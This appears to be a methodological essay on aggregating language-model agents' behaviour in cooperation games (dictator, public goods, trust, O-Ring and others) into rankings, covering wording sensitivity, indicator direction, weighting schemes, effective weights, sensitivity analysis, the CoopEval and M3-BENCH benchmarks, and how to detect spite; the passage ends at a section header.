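Changing the wording of a single game can turn it into a different test for a language model. Repeated runs of one prompt don't reveal this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, points out that agreement between such runs generalises only to that prompt and model. If each cooperation game in a set has only one wording, the effect of wording is mixed into σ²_ag, so the evaluator can't tell whether an agent is responding to the game or to its description.

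Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic tasks, with different stories but the same payoffs. For each of four models, they fitted a simple regression on some of the versions to predict the model's choices from the payoffs, then used it to predict choices in a version they had left out. They compared these predictions with those of a regression fitted to the left-out version. If a model responded only to the payoffs, the two regressions should agree apart from sampling error.

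The main measure of disagreement is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the most that the two regressions' averages could differ on any criterion that scores each pair of predicted and actual choices between 0 and 1. The mean distance was .349 overall. It was only .052 for choices between lotteries, but .464 for the public goods game, .480 for the ultimatum game, and .525 for both the dictator game and the trust game. The games that researchers use most to measure cooperation were therefore the most sensitive to wording.

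But these distances overstate the practical problem because they describe a worst case. Dong and colleagues calculated them by sorting the predictions into up to 20 bins. If one regression always predicts gifts of about 49% and the other about 50%, their predictions can fall into different bins and produce a large distance, although the difference hardly matters. On an ordinary measure of prediction error, the regressions from other wordings did only slightly worse, by about 3% when the model answered directly and 1% when it reasoned step by step first. Knowing which wording a model had seen explained an additional 7.6% of the variation in its choices when it answered directly and 3.4% when it reasoned first.

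Whether step-by-step reasoning helped depended on the game. It reduced the mean distance by 80% in games presented as a table of payoffs but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game, where the models often reasoned about fairness.

Wording can change a ranking of agents only if it affects some agents more than others. A story that makes every model 10 points more generous leaves their order unchanged. The study analyses each model separately, so it doesn't show whether wording affects models unequally. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* found almost no effect when it compared two prompt styles, but the wordings were similar, and opposite changes in individual models could cancel in its average over 41 models. The safest approach is to write several clearly different versions of each game and give all of them to every agent.

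### Six games and a team task

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, reports the strongest test so far of whether cooperation games predict useful behaviour. They tested 41 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, in six games. Each game had ten players in two groups of five, and each player usually chose a number from 0 to 10.

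In the weakest-link game, players choose an effort level, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level chosen. In the common-pool game, players extract points from a shared pool of 100, and the remainder triples before they divide it. A second version of this game lets players pay to punish members of their own group. In the collective-risk game, players must together contribute 100 points over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. In the public goods game, players can keep points, give them to their own group or give them to everyone.

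The O-Ring game is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Players withdraw points from a shared pool to raise the quality of their own work, and pay for what they withdraw. Each group's output is proportional to the share of the pool that remains and to the product of its members' quality levels, so one low-quality contribution can ruin it. Everyone is rewarded only if both groups reach a minimum output.

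The same models then worked in teams to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. Four teams of two or three agents handled the data, the modelling, the evaluation and the writing in sequence, and all shared one computing budget. The datasets were artificial, so the correct findings were known. A separate language model graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness. The analysis covers 17,388 runs under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

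Kumar and colleagues estimated how each game behaviour related to the grades, which run from 0 to 1, holding constant the other five behaviours, model size and three tests of general ability. The table gives the expected change in each grade for a model one standard deviation higher on the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Best level for everyone | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
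| Weakest-link effort | 10 | +.019 | −.039 | −.096 |
| Common-pool extraction | 0 | −.065 | +.651 | +.043 |
| Extraction with punishment available | 0 | +.020 | −.520 | +.311 |
| Collective-risk contribution | About 1 | +.002 | +.013 | −.023 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | 6 | −.023 | −.162 | −.232 |
| Public goods contribution to own group | 10 | −.052 | +.151 | −.268 |

Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but these were less complete and of lower quality. Models that contributed more to their own group in the public goods game, probably the most familiar measure of cooperation here, wrote higher-quality reports that were less accurate and less complete. O-Ring withdrawal was the only measure associated with worse results on all three grades.

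An evaluator could reverse extraction and withdrawal, so that higher numbers always meant more cooperation, and then average all six behaviours. By these estimates, a model one standard deviation higher on every behaviour would score about .04 higher on accuracy and .16 higher on quality, but .51 lower on completeness. Few models are likely to differ from the average in this way, so these totals are not realistic forecasts, but they show that a higher mean could predict better results on some outcomes and worse results on others.

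Some of the individual estimates are fragile. The two extraction measures have very large effects on quality with opposite signs, which often happens when a regression includes two closely related predictors. A model that extracts one standard deviation more in both versions would be expected to gain .13 in quality, far less than .651. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the game behaviours first and the grades afterwards, the link between weakest-link effort and completeness shrank from −.096 to −.022 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The three O-Ring results held up under this check.

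There are also fewer independent cases than runs. Each model has one set of game scores, so the regression has only 41 sets, from 12 model families, with which to estimate the effects of six behaviours and five measures of ability and model type. The regression for the grades has no term for other lasting differences between models, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Kumar and colleagues describe the results as predictive associations, because some unmeasured ability could improve both play and reports. Still, the results support keeping the six behaviours separate.

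### When more is not more cooperative

Another problem with averaging raw choices is that a higher choice isn't always better, as the best levels in the table show. In the collective-risk game, ten players need 100 points over ten rounds, so the fair share is 1 point per player per round. (The paper gives 1.25, which doesn't match its settings.) Several small models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B, contributed between 8.7 and 9.8 points, while larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 contributed between 1.0 and 2.1.

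If an evaluator coded these contributions as shares of the maximum, the small models would score around .90 and the larger ones between .10 and .21, even though the small models were wasting points. Each player receives 10 points a round. If everyone contributes 1 point a round, the group reaches its target and each player keeps 90 points, compared with only 10 if everyone contributes 9. Even a group that contributes nothing does better on average than one that contributes 9, because each player has an even chance of keeping all 100 points.

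The small models' choices in other games suggest that their high contributions didn't reflect generosity. They chose almost the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, where high effort helps the group, but they also took 9.5 to 10 points from the common pool, where taking more hurts everyone. The simplest explanation is that they tended to choose high numbers whatever the game. A mean that included both contributions and effort would count this tendency as cooperation twice.

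Withdrawal in the O-Ring game has an intermediate optimum too. If all ten players withdraw 5 points, each group's output is 23, below the required 50. At 6 points, output is 54 and everyone receives the reward. At 10 points, the groups also succeed, but each player withdraws 4 points more than necessary. Withdrawing less is therefore more cooperative above 6 points and less cooperative below it. The negative association with report grades doesn't show whether the better models withdrew more or less than 6 points.

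One solution is to divide what the group would earn if everyone played like the agent by the most the group could earn. In the collective-risk game, contributing 1 point scores 1, contributing nothing scores .56, and contributing 9 scores .11. This works well for games with a clear joint goal, but it would not work for the dictator game, where every division has the same total, so the evaluator still has to decide how much giving is best.

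### A procedure for deciding

An evaluator can take these decisions in the following order, ideally before seeing the final scores.

1. Write down the claim that the mean should support. "B has more of a cooperative trait than C", "B will cooperate more than C in our supply negotiations" and "B is better than C by our priorities" require different evidence.

2. Check the direction of every indicator over its whole range. If the best choice is in the middle, score the result for the group or the distance from the best choice. Leave out any game in which the evaluator can't say what better behaviour would be.

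3. Run a pilot in which every agent plays the same games, with the same partners and in several wordings. Kumar and colleagues found that about 20 simulations of a game were enough for a good estimate of a model's behaviour, so after that it usually makes sense to spend the budget on more games or wordings.

4. For a claim about a trait, average only games that pass the tests for a common trait, and keep games in which cooperation pays separate from games in which it requires a sacrifice. For the invented agents, that means reporting restraint separately.

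5. For a claim about a set of situations, define the set, draw the games from it and calculate the reliability with σ²_ag counted as error. With the variances used above and ten runs per game, a reliability of .80 requires seven games and .90 requires fourteen. If the score has a pass mark, include the differences between games in the error as well.

6. For a claim about values, publish the weights and the reasons for them, and report the mean only as a summary of the games played. Here the evaluator needs enough runs of each game to make chance differences small, but doesn't need the games to correlate.

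7. If none of these claims is defensible, publish the profile without a mean. An evaluator who must still choose one agent can compare the profiles directly and record which differences decided the choice.

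## Setting weights and checking the ranking

The ranking of the four invented agents depends entirely on the weights. Giving, contributions and returns each rank the agents A, B, C, D, while restraint ranks them D, C, B, A, so either agent in any pair can score higher under some set of weights. An evaluator who publishes a total therefore needs to know how easily different but equally reasonable weights would change the order.

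### Crossing points

Let w be the weight on restraint, and split the remaining 1 − w equally over the other three indicators. An agent's score is then

score = (1 − w)G + wR

where G is the mean of its giving, contribution and return, and R is its restraint. For A, G is .867 and R is .20, so its score is .867 − .667w and falls as restraint counts for more. B scores .70 at any weight, because all four of its values are .70. The two agents tie when .867 − .667w = .70, which gives w = .167/.667, or .25. A plain average happens to give restraint exactly this weight, and that is the only reason A and B tie in it.

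The same calculation for the other five pairs gives five more crossing points, and the order changes at each one:

| Weight on restraint | Order |
|---|---|
| Below .25 | A, B, C, D |
| .25 to .29 | B, A, C, D |
| .29 to .35 | B, C, A, D |
| .35 to .41 | C, B, A, D |
| .41 to .57 | C, B, D, A |
| .57 to .84 | C, D, B, A |
| Above .84 | D, C, B, A |

At w = .5 the scores are .76 for C, .70 for B, .65 for D and .53 for A. A is tied for first at w = .25 but last at w = .5, and a sensible person might choose either weight.

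Error in the indicators also makes the crossing points uncertain. Suppose A's restraint of .20 was measured over 25 chances to burn money, which gives it a standard error of .08. Changing it by one standard error either way moves the crossing point between A and B to .22 or .28, so an evaluator who has settled on a weight of .25 can't tell which of the two ranks higher.

### Where weights come from

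Most composite indicators weight all their indicators equally, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that rank countries. Equal weights are easy to explain and leave an evaluator little room to favour a particular agent. But the ranking depends on what is weighted equally. If each behaviour gets the same weight, restraint counts for .25 and A ties with B for first place. If each domain gets the same weight, generosity and restraint count for .50 each and A comes last. An evaluator could also treat trust-game returns as a third domain, because they repay a favour. Each domain then counts for a third, and B and C tie at .70.

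When each behaviour gets equal weight, the weights also depend on which games the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator adds a second dictator game, restraint's weight drops to .20, although nobody has decided that harm matters less. Developers of country indices often respond to such double counting by giving correlated indicators less weight, but the OECD handbook warns against doing this on the basis of correlation alone. In its example, an e-business index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at .88 but could still describe different things. Setting weights per domain solves the problem more directly, because extra giving games no longer affect restraint's weight, but someone has to decide where one domain ends and another begins, and justify that choice.

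Factor loadings are a good source of weights if the total is meant to estimate a trait. With standardised indicators and independent errors, the best estimate weights each indicator in proportion to λ/(1 − λ²), so an indicator that follows the trait closely gets much more weight. Loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 give weights of .43, .26, .18 and .13. These weights correct for noise and overlap but don't reflect how much anyone cares about each behaviour.

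Weights taken from principal components can go wrong when an evaluator forgets this. The first component of the four invented agents' standardised scores accounts for 94% of the variation, and its weights are .51 for giving, .51 for contributions, .50 for returns and −.48 for restraint. The negative weight on restraint would reward agents for burning money, because the generous agents in this group burn more of it. One method in the OECD handbook squares the loadings before turning them into weights. Here that would give nearly equal weights of .26, .26, .25 and .23, which look harmless but hide the fact that restraint's loading has the opposite sign to the other three.

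Weights can also come from a regression that predicts an outcome, such as the profit from later negotiations. They then have a definite meaning, as the weights that best predicted this outcome in the sample, but they may be wrong for any other outcome. In the study of 41 models, several would change sign if the outcome were the completeness of a report instead of its accuracy. The weights are also unstable when indicators are closely related. Giving and contributions correlate at .98 here, which makes the standard error of each coefficient about five times what it would be if the two were unrelated. There is also a moral problem. If agents that burn money frighten their partners into better terms, a regression on profit will give restraint a negative weight, because the outcome doesn't include the partners' losses.

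The remaining option is to ask people. In a budget allocation, experts divide 100 points among the indicators and the evaluator averages their answers. The OECD handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators and advises choosing experts with a broad view of the subject instead of specialists in one indicator. At the top level, where an index of sustainable development has to weigh the economy against the environment, it says that ordinary voters should take the experts' place. Weighing generosity against harm seems to be the same kind of choice. A known weakness of budget allocation is that people may give points to whatever they think needs urgent attention. Someone who has just read about agents sabotaging each other could give restraint 60 points without wanting the exchange rate between indicators that this implies.

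The weights in an average set the exchange rates between indicators. Suppose restraint has weight w and the other three indicators share the rest equally. At w = .25, an extra .10 of restraint makes up for .10 less giving. At w = .5, it makes up for .30 less, because the weight on giving falls to .167. Respondents who are asked only how "important" each indicator is don't see this trade-off. In conjoint analysis, they instead choose between whole profiles, and the evaluator infers the weights from their choices. Here, given the crossing points at .25 and .35, someone who prefers B to A must put more than .25 on restraint, and someone who also prefers B to C must put less than .35 on it. Two easy questions therefore narrow the weight to a range of .10. The answers still depend on who is asked and how the evaluator describes the agents.

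The choice of weighting method can move a country several places in the handbook's running example, an index of technological achievement for 23 countries built from eight indicators. South Korea comes fifth with equal weights or factor-analysis weights, fourth with a budget allocation, and second when experts compare the indicators two at a time. The paired comparisons nearly double the weight on university education, from .13 to .25. Finland comes first under every method, though it ties for first under one.

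That method, known as "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. No country can then complain of unfair treatment, but many may get a perfect score. All four invented agents would get one, because each comes first under some set of weights.

### How rescaling changes the weights

Rescaling the indicators can change how much each one counts, even if the evaluator leaves the stated weights alone. Min-max scaling, a common step in building an index, subtracts the group's lowest value on each indicator and divides by the range, so that the worst agent on that indicator gets 0 and the best gets 1. After this step, the four agents' plain averages are .75 for A, .69 for B, .59 for C and .25 for D, which breaks the earlier tie and puts A clearly first.

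This happens because restraint has the widest range, from .20 to 1.00. Min-max scaling therefore divides it by .80, while it divides giving and contributions by .60 and returns by .50. In the original units, the weights become .25 each for giving and contributions, .30 for returns and only .19 for restraint. Standardising has nearly the same effect and leaves restraint with .18. The weights also depend on which agents are in the group. Without A, restraint ranges only from .70 to 1.00, and its weight under min-max scaling rises to .31. Adding one agent can therefore change how much each measure counts relative to the others when an evaluator compares two other agents.

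With real agents, the distortion could easily go the other way. Suppose every agent burns money in 0 to 15% of its chances, so restraint ranges from .85 to 1.00, while giving ranges from 0 to .60. In a plain average of four indicators, restraint can move the total by at most .04 and giving by .15. After min-max scaling, each can move it by .25, so a difference in harm counts as much as a difference four times as large in giving. The evaluator might want that weighting, but should choose it deliberately.

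The simplest protection is not to rescale the indicators. Shares and rates from 0 to 1 already have a meaning that doesn't depend on the group, and the OECD handbook notes that normalising indicators that already share a standard can lose information. If an evaluator has to rescale, fixed endpoints are safer than the current sample's best and worst values.

### Nominal and effective weights

Even on unchanged scales, the nominal weight doesn't show how much an indicator contributes to differences between agents. The effective weight does. The psychometricians Julian Stanley and Marilyn Wang introduced it in the late 1960s, and it equals

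effective weight of i = wᵢ × cov(xᵢ, C) / var(C)

where C is the total, var is the variance, and cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together without removing their units as a correlation does. The effective weights always add up to 1. In the plain average of the four agents, every nominal weight is .25, but the effective weights are .53 for giving, .51 for contributions, .48 for returns and −.53 for restraint.

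Restraint has a negative effective weight even though it counts positively in the formula. If A stopped burning money, its total would rise. The effective weight, however, compares different agents, and in this group the restrained ones give so much less that they end up with lower totals. The total correlates at −.62 with restraint, so a buyer who picks agents by their totals will tend to pick the more harmful ones.

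The total's correlation with restraint stays negative until restraint's nominal weight reaches about .37. At a weight of about .40, the total correlates equally with restraint and with the mean of the other three indicators, but only at .24. Because restraint and that mean move in nearly opposite directions, no choice of positive weights can make the total correlate strongly with both.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured the size of such gaps in six published indices. They illustrate the cause with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. All three have the same spread, but teaching and administration correlate at .7 and publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation with the total is then .66 for teaching and for administration, but only .23 for publications. The three generosity games reduce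 restraint's influence on the total in the same way, and more strongly because they correlate negatively with restraint.

Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by the share of the variation in the total that would disappear, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. These shares can add up to more than 100% when indicators are correlated. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights of the four indicators ranged from 11% to 33%, but their influence ranged only from 78% to 84%. All four ranked countries in much the same way, so Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index had the largest gap between weight and influence. It gave two of its five parts the same weight, 2/7 each, but fixing one would have removed 64% of the variation in the total and fixing the other only 6%, because some of the parts were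 negatively correlated.

They also looked for weights that would give each indicator its declared influence. For four of the five indices they tried this on, the only solution included negative weights, so no set of non-negative weights would have worked.

Unlike the effective weight, their measure is always positive, which is a drawback for cooperation games. For restraint it would be about .39, a respectable figure that doesn't show that the direction is reversed, so an evaluator should report the sign as well. Evaluators also shouldn't adjust the nominal weights until the effective ones look right, because the effective weights change with every new group of agents. If no agent in a group ever harmed anyone, restraint would rightly have an effective weight of zero, since the agents would not differ in it.

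### The geometric mean

An evaluator who dislikes the tie between A and B can keep the weights and use the geometric mean, which for four indicators is the fourth root of their product. For A, the product is .90 × .90 × .80 × .20 = .1296, and its fourth root is .60. The others get .70 (B), .64 (C) and .41 (D), so the order is B, C, A, D. The OECD handbook has a similar example in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another scores 6 on everything. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

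The geometric mean gives equal percentage changes the same weight. Doubling A's restraint from .20 to .40 would make up for halving its giving from .90 to .45. For small changes, a point of restraint raises A's score as much as 4.5 points of giving, while for B, whose values are equal, a point of either has the same effect. Improvement therefore counts most where an agent is worst, which is often reasonable. A now leads B only if the weight on restraint is below about .14, instead of .25.

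But the rule penalises any low value, whether from harm or stinginess. D has never hurt anyone and still comes last, well behind A. An agent that gave nothing in the dictator game, as many people do, would score zero overall however well it behaved elsewhere. Percentages also need a true zero, so an evaluator can't take the geometric mean of standardised scores, half of which are usually negative. The geometric mean reduces compensation but doesn't prevent it, so anyone who wants to exclude agents above a certain rate of harm needs a separate minimum standard.

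The handbook also describes methods that rule out compensation by counting wins. One agent beats another if it is ahead on indicators that carry more than half the weight, regardless of the size of the lead. With equal weights per behaviour, A comes first because it beats every other agent on three of the four indicators. A large advantage can't make up for a small defect under this rule, but a large defect also counts no more than a small one, so A's restraint could fall from .20 to zero without changing the result. With half the weight on restraint, every pair ties, and with more than half, the order is D, C, B, A.

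### Testing the ranking

Since no method is clearly right, an evaluator can apply several and see what survives. The OECD handbook distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which asks how far the results move when the choices change, from sensitivity analysis, which asks which choice moved them. For four agents, a table is enough for both:

| Scale | Equal weights per | Mean | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
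| Original | Behaviour | Arithmetic | .70 | .70 | .66 | .48 |
| Original | Behaviour | Geometric | .60 | .70 | .64 | .41 |
| Original | Domain | Arithmetic | .53 | .70 | .76 | .65 |
| Original | Domain | Geometric | .42 | .70 | .73 | .55 |
| Min-max | Behaviour | Arithmetic | .75 | .69 | .59 | .25 |
| Min-max | Domain | Arithmetic | .50 | .67 | .71 | .50 |

(The geometric mean is useless after min-max scaling, because the lowest agent on any indicator gets a total of zero.)

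A can come anywhere from first to last. B is always first or second, C ranges from first to third, and D is never above third. B and C beat D in all six rows, so those two comparisons are fairly safe. A's rank depends most on whether weights are set per behaviour or per domain. Changing the mean matters less. It drops A from joint first to third when weights are set per behaviour, and doesn't change the order when they are set per domain.

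With more agents and indicators, evaluators usually draw thousands of random sets of weights and record how often each agent wins. The result depends on how they draw the weights. If every set of four positive weights that adds up to 1 is equally likely, A beats B in 57% of the draws. If the evaluator draws the weight on restraint evenly between 0 and 1 and splits the rest equally, A beats B in only 25%. The average weight on restraint is .25 in the first procedure and .50 in the second, so evaluators who choose a procedure are still choosing whether to weight behaviours or domains equally. C's lead over D is much more robust, since C wins in more than 99% of the draws under one procedure and 84% under the other.

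The European Commission's Joint Research Centre's *COIN Tool* implements many of the handbook's recommendations, so an evaluator need not program everything from scratch.

### Two AI benchmarks

Weights can also enter a ranking through the choice of partners. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six language models play four social dilemmas, both in their basic form and with arrangements that can make cooperation profitable, such as repeated play or binding contracts. They rank the models by the payoffs they earn, using three rules. The mean payoff counts every partner equally. "Fitness" is the payoff in a population that has adapted over 1,000 steps, in which successful models became more common and unsuccessful ones nearly disappeared. It therefore gives most of the weight to successful partners. The deviation rating uses game theory to rank the models in a way that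 doesn't change if someone adds copies of a model that is already there. With contracts, the results were:

| Model | Mean payoff | Fitness | Average rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.14 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 1.06 | .98 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | .83 | .90 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | .78 | .71 | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .56 | .80 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | .45 | .37 | 4.8 |

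Each game's payoffs are rescaled before averaging, so that 0 is what a model gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates. Otherwise the trust game, with payoffs of up to 20, would outweigh the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can get at most 3.

Claude ranks fifth by mean payoff, fourth by fitness and joint third by deviation rating. Tewolde and colleagues explain that it was sometimes too nice to models that defected, which mattered less once those models became rare. The shift is uncertain, because the margins of error on the mean payoffs of Claude and Qwen are almost .30. Ranks can shift more in a single game. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best against an even mix of partners to second-worst after the population had adapted.

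None of these rules ranks models by how cooperative they are. In the basic games, which had no arrangement to support cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of them, while the other models almost always defected. GPT-4o came last under all three rules because its partners took advantage of it. A buyer who read the ranking as a measure of cooperativeness would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o was the least cooperative model.

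*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an ordinary composite. It scores 11 models in 24 games on what they do, the reasons they give, and what they say to other players. By default, these three scores get equal weights, as do the remaining two when a game doesn't allow talking. The behaviour scores can include payoffs and wins as well as cooperation rates, so the total is closer to a measure of general social skill than of cooperativeness.

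Xie and colleagues tested four other sets of weights and report that the new rankings agreed well with the original (Kendall's tau was .85 to .93, so at most 7 or 8% of the pairs switched places) and that the top three models never changed. But this is hard to reconcile with the averages they publish for each level of difficulty. If we average those over the four levels with equal weights on the three views, the top three are GPT-5.1 (88.3), Claude Opus 4.5 (88.1) and Gemini-3 Pro (85.6). If we leave out communication, as one of their tests did, the top three are GPT-5 pro (90.7), DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.8) and GPT-5.1 (89.1). Games without talking would narrow this difference in the official totals, but probably not remove it.

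The change makes sense because models built for long reasoning scored very well on their reasons and poorly on communication. GPT-5 pro, for example, averaged 93.4 on reasons and 74.5 on communication. Xie and colleagues print the scores for all three views side by side, so readers can do this calculation themselves. But their test covers only the weights on the views, and the ranking also depends on how much each of the 24 games counts.

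### What to publish

A published ranking should state the weights, the reasons for them and, in plain words, the exchange rate between indicators. Readers learn more from "burning money in one more chance out of ten cancels out .20 more giving" than from "restraint has a weight of .40". If the weights come from a survey, the evaluator should say who answered and what they were asked. The ranking should also show the indicator values on their original scales next to the total, so that readers with other priorities can reweight them. It should include the effective weights with their signs, so that readers can see whether the total is negatively related to something it is meant to reward.

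The ranks need ranges, and the evaluator should fix the set of alternative weights before seeing which agents they favour. Suppose an evaluator chooses a weight of .40 on restraint but accepts that anything from .25 to .50 would be reasonable. The result for the four agents would look like this:

| Agent | Score | Rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | .72 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | .70 | 2 | 1–2 |
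| A | .60 | 3 | 1–4 |
| D | .58 | 4 | 3–4 |

These ranges cover only the choice of weights. Chance differences between runs and the choice of games would widen them, and either could reverse C's .02 lead over B. A careful evaluator would report that B and C are too close to rank, and that C is ahead only if restraint is weighted above .35.

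## Finding spite that a total conceals

Agent A ties for first place in the plain average even though it pays to destroy a blameless partner's points 80% of the time it has the chance. A's large gifts compensate for the harm in the average. Spite can also go undetected, however the scores are combined, if the games never give the agents a chance to show it.

### Spite that nobody measures

In a dictator game, the dictator can't give less than zero, so a spiteful agent gets the same score as a greedy one. Public goods games have the same limit unless players can also destroy each other's points.

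A statistical model can also conceal spite. Abels and colleagues estimated how much weight language models place on a partner's payoff, but they restricted that weight to between 0 and 1, which ruled out negative values. Their formula also has a weight for inequality, which can take either sign. But a spiteful agent prefers a larger gap when it is ahead and a smaller one when it is behind, and a single weight can't represent both preferences. The estimated inequality weight could therefore come out near zero and make the agent look merely selfish.

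### Spite and its relatives

Costly punishment looks like spite, except that it follows a wrong. Envy is a response to someone who has more, so a purely envious agent should stop doing harm once it is ahead. An inequality-averse agent dislikes gaps in either direction, so it may give points away when it has more and destroy another player's points when it has less.

Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish spite from punishment by its purpose. Punishment is meant to change the target's future behaviour, while a spiteful agent's goal is the harm itself. They illustrate this with two experiments, in which chimpanzees mostly cut off a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, whereas capuchin monkeys did so when the partner had more, regardless of how it got the food. Watson and colleagues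 call the capuchins spiteful, but envy or aversion to inequality would explain the behaviour equally well.

A single harmful choice rarely reveals its purpose, so an evaluator has to vary the circumstances and see when the harm stops. A simple formula shows which circumstances matter:

utility = own + β(other − own)

Here "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs, and β (beta) is the weight the agent gives to the difference between them. Suppose an agent has a β of .5 when it is ahead and −.5 when it is behind. We write each outcome as (own, other). The agent values (10,2) at 10 + .5 × (2 − 10), or 6, and (8,8) at 8. It therefore chooses (8,8), giving up 2 points so that the other player gets 6 more. When it is behind, it values (4,12) at 4 − .5 × 8, or 0, and (3,6) at 3 − .5 × 3, or 1.5. It therefore chooses (3,6), giving up 1 point so that the other player gets 6 fewer.

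The gift and the destruction cancel out. Other players receive 8 + 6 = 14 points from this agent, and they would receive 2 + 12 = 14 from a selfish agent, which would choose (10,2) and (4,12). A score based on the net effect on others would be the same for both agents, although only the first gives up its own points to change others' payoffs, and it does so every time.

However, this agent isn't spiteful. Both of its choices shrink the gap between the players, which fits aversion to inequality. A purely spiteful agent has a negative β whether it is ahead or behind. To tell the two apart, the evaluator can give an agent that is already ahead a chance to harm the other player, for example with a choice between (10,6) and (9,0). The table adds this choice and one between (4,12) and (3,18), in which an agent that is behind can help the other player.

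| Type (β ahead, β behind) | Ahead: pay 2 to give 6 | Behind: pay 1 to destroy 6 | Ahead: pay 1 to destroy 6 | Behind: pay 1 to give 6 | Net effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (0, 0) | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Averse to inequality (.5, −.5) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Envious (0, −.5) | No | Yes | No | No | −6 |
| Spiteful (−.5, −.5) | No | Yes | Yes | No | −12 |
| Altruistic (.5, .5) | Yes | No | No | Yes | +12 |

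Three of the five types of agent pay to do harm when they are behind, but only the spiteful type does so when it is ahead. A money-burning game that always puts the agent behind therefore can't identify spite.

The gift is ambiguous too, because choosing (8,8) over (10,2) raises the joint total from 12 to 16. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin found that people cared more about raising everyone's payoffs than about reducing differences. An agent with that motive would also choose (8,8), but it wouldn't choose (3,6) over (4,12).

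An agent that is ahead may still harm others for reasons other than spite. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, the people who could burn their targets' money earned at least £2.25 and the targets at most £2.00, so they can't have burned it because they were paid less in total. But they may have done so because the targets' earnings looked undeserved. A test for spite therefore needs an agent that is ahead and has no grievance.

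Economists have a procedure for measuring the two positions separately. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach*, sorts people into types by their answers to two-way choices, some made when ahead and some when behind. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2021), in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, note that its key assumption is that the strength of concern for the other player depends only on who has more. The formula above makes the same assumption. Separating the two positions also helps to predict behaviour. In experiments spread over more than a year, Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and Müller found that people who were kind when ahead were more trustworthy in a trust game and contributed more to a public good.

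At least one language model, Google's Gemma, may resemble the agent in the example. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates values for Gemma that correspond to a β of about .54 when it is ahead and −.45 when it is behind. The −.45 is doubtful because, in the standard version of this utility model, it implies that Gemma would refuse ultimatum offers below about 24%, yet Gemma accepted any positive offer.

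### The price of harm

Whether a test detects harm also depends on how much harm each point can do. Suppose each point spent changes the other player's payoff by r points, where r is greater than 1. In the formula, an agent helps if its β is above 1/(r + 1) and harms if its β is below −1/(r − 1). At r = 2, these thresholds are .33 and −1. The agent in the example would give when ahead but never destroy anything when behind, so it would get a perfect restraint score. At r = 6, the thresholds are .14 and −.20, and the same agent would do both. Using the same r for help and harm makes generosity easier to detect than harm.

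This helps reconcile two human experiments whose results seem to conflict. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) had 48 students in Maastricht bid in 16 auctions, in which the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Everyone learned the highest opening bid before making a final bid. A student who didn't want to win could therefore raise the winner's price, at no cost or risk, by bidding just below the leader. An identical item was available later at a fixed price, so losing the auction usually didn't matter. Winners couldn't tell whether someone had raised the price on purpose.

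Kimbrough and Reiss divided each increase by the largest increase the student could have made without winning. Nearly 70% of the resulting ratios were zero or one. Of the 45 students who had a chance to do harm, five did as much as possible every time and six never did any. An average would describe few of these students well.

Harm cost nothing in these auctions, so it wasn't spite in the strict sense. When harm is free, the formula predicts maximum harm for any negative β, however small, so the results suggest how many students were willing to do harm but not how strongly they wanted to. Kimbrough and Reiss classed 73.3% of the students as consistent because their behaviour showed no significant trend. This is weak evidence of a stable trait, since each student had only eight or nine chances on average, too few to detect any but a strong trend.

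In an online game run by Watson and colleagues, each of 346 people could spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three times as much. About 66.5% raised it, 25.1% left it alone and 8.4% lowered it. At this rate, only people with a β below −.5 count as harmful under the formula, whereas in the auction, where doing harm is free, anyone with a β below zero does. The option to help may also have reduced the share who did harm. Watson and colleagues suspect that games in which players can only do harm or do nothing overstate spite, because some players want to act and have no way to help. Even the 8.4% may be too high, since of the 16 harmful players who answered a follow-up question, only nine correctly said that they had lowered the score.

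These results support testing whether AI agents do harm at several prices, including a very low one, and always offering them a way to help. The evaluator should also report how often each agent did no harm and how often it did the maximum harm, because an average of .50 could come from either a moderate agent or one that alternates between extremes.

### When reasoning models punish less

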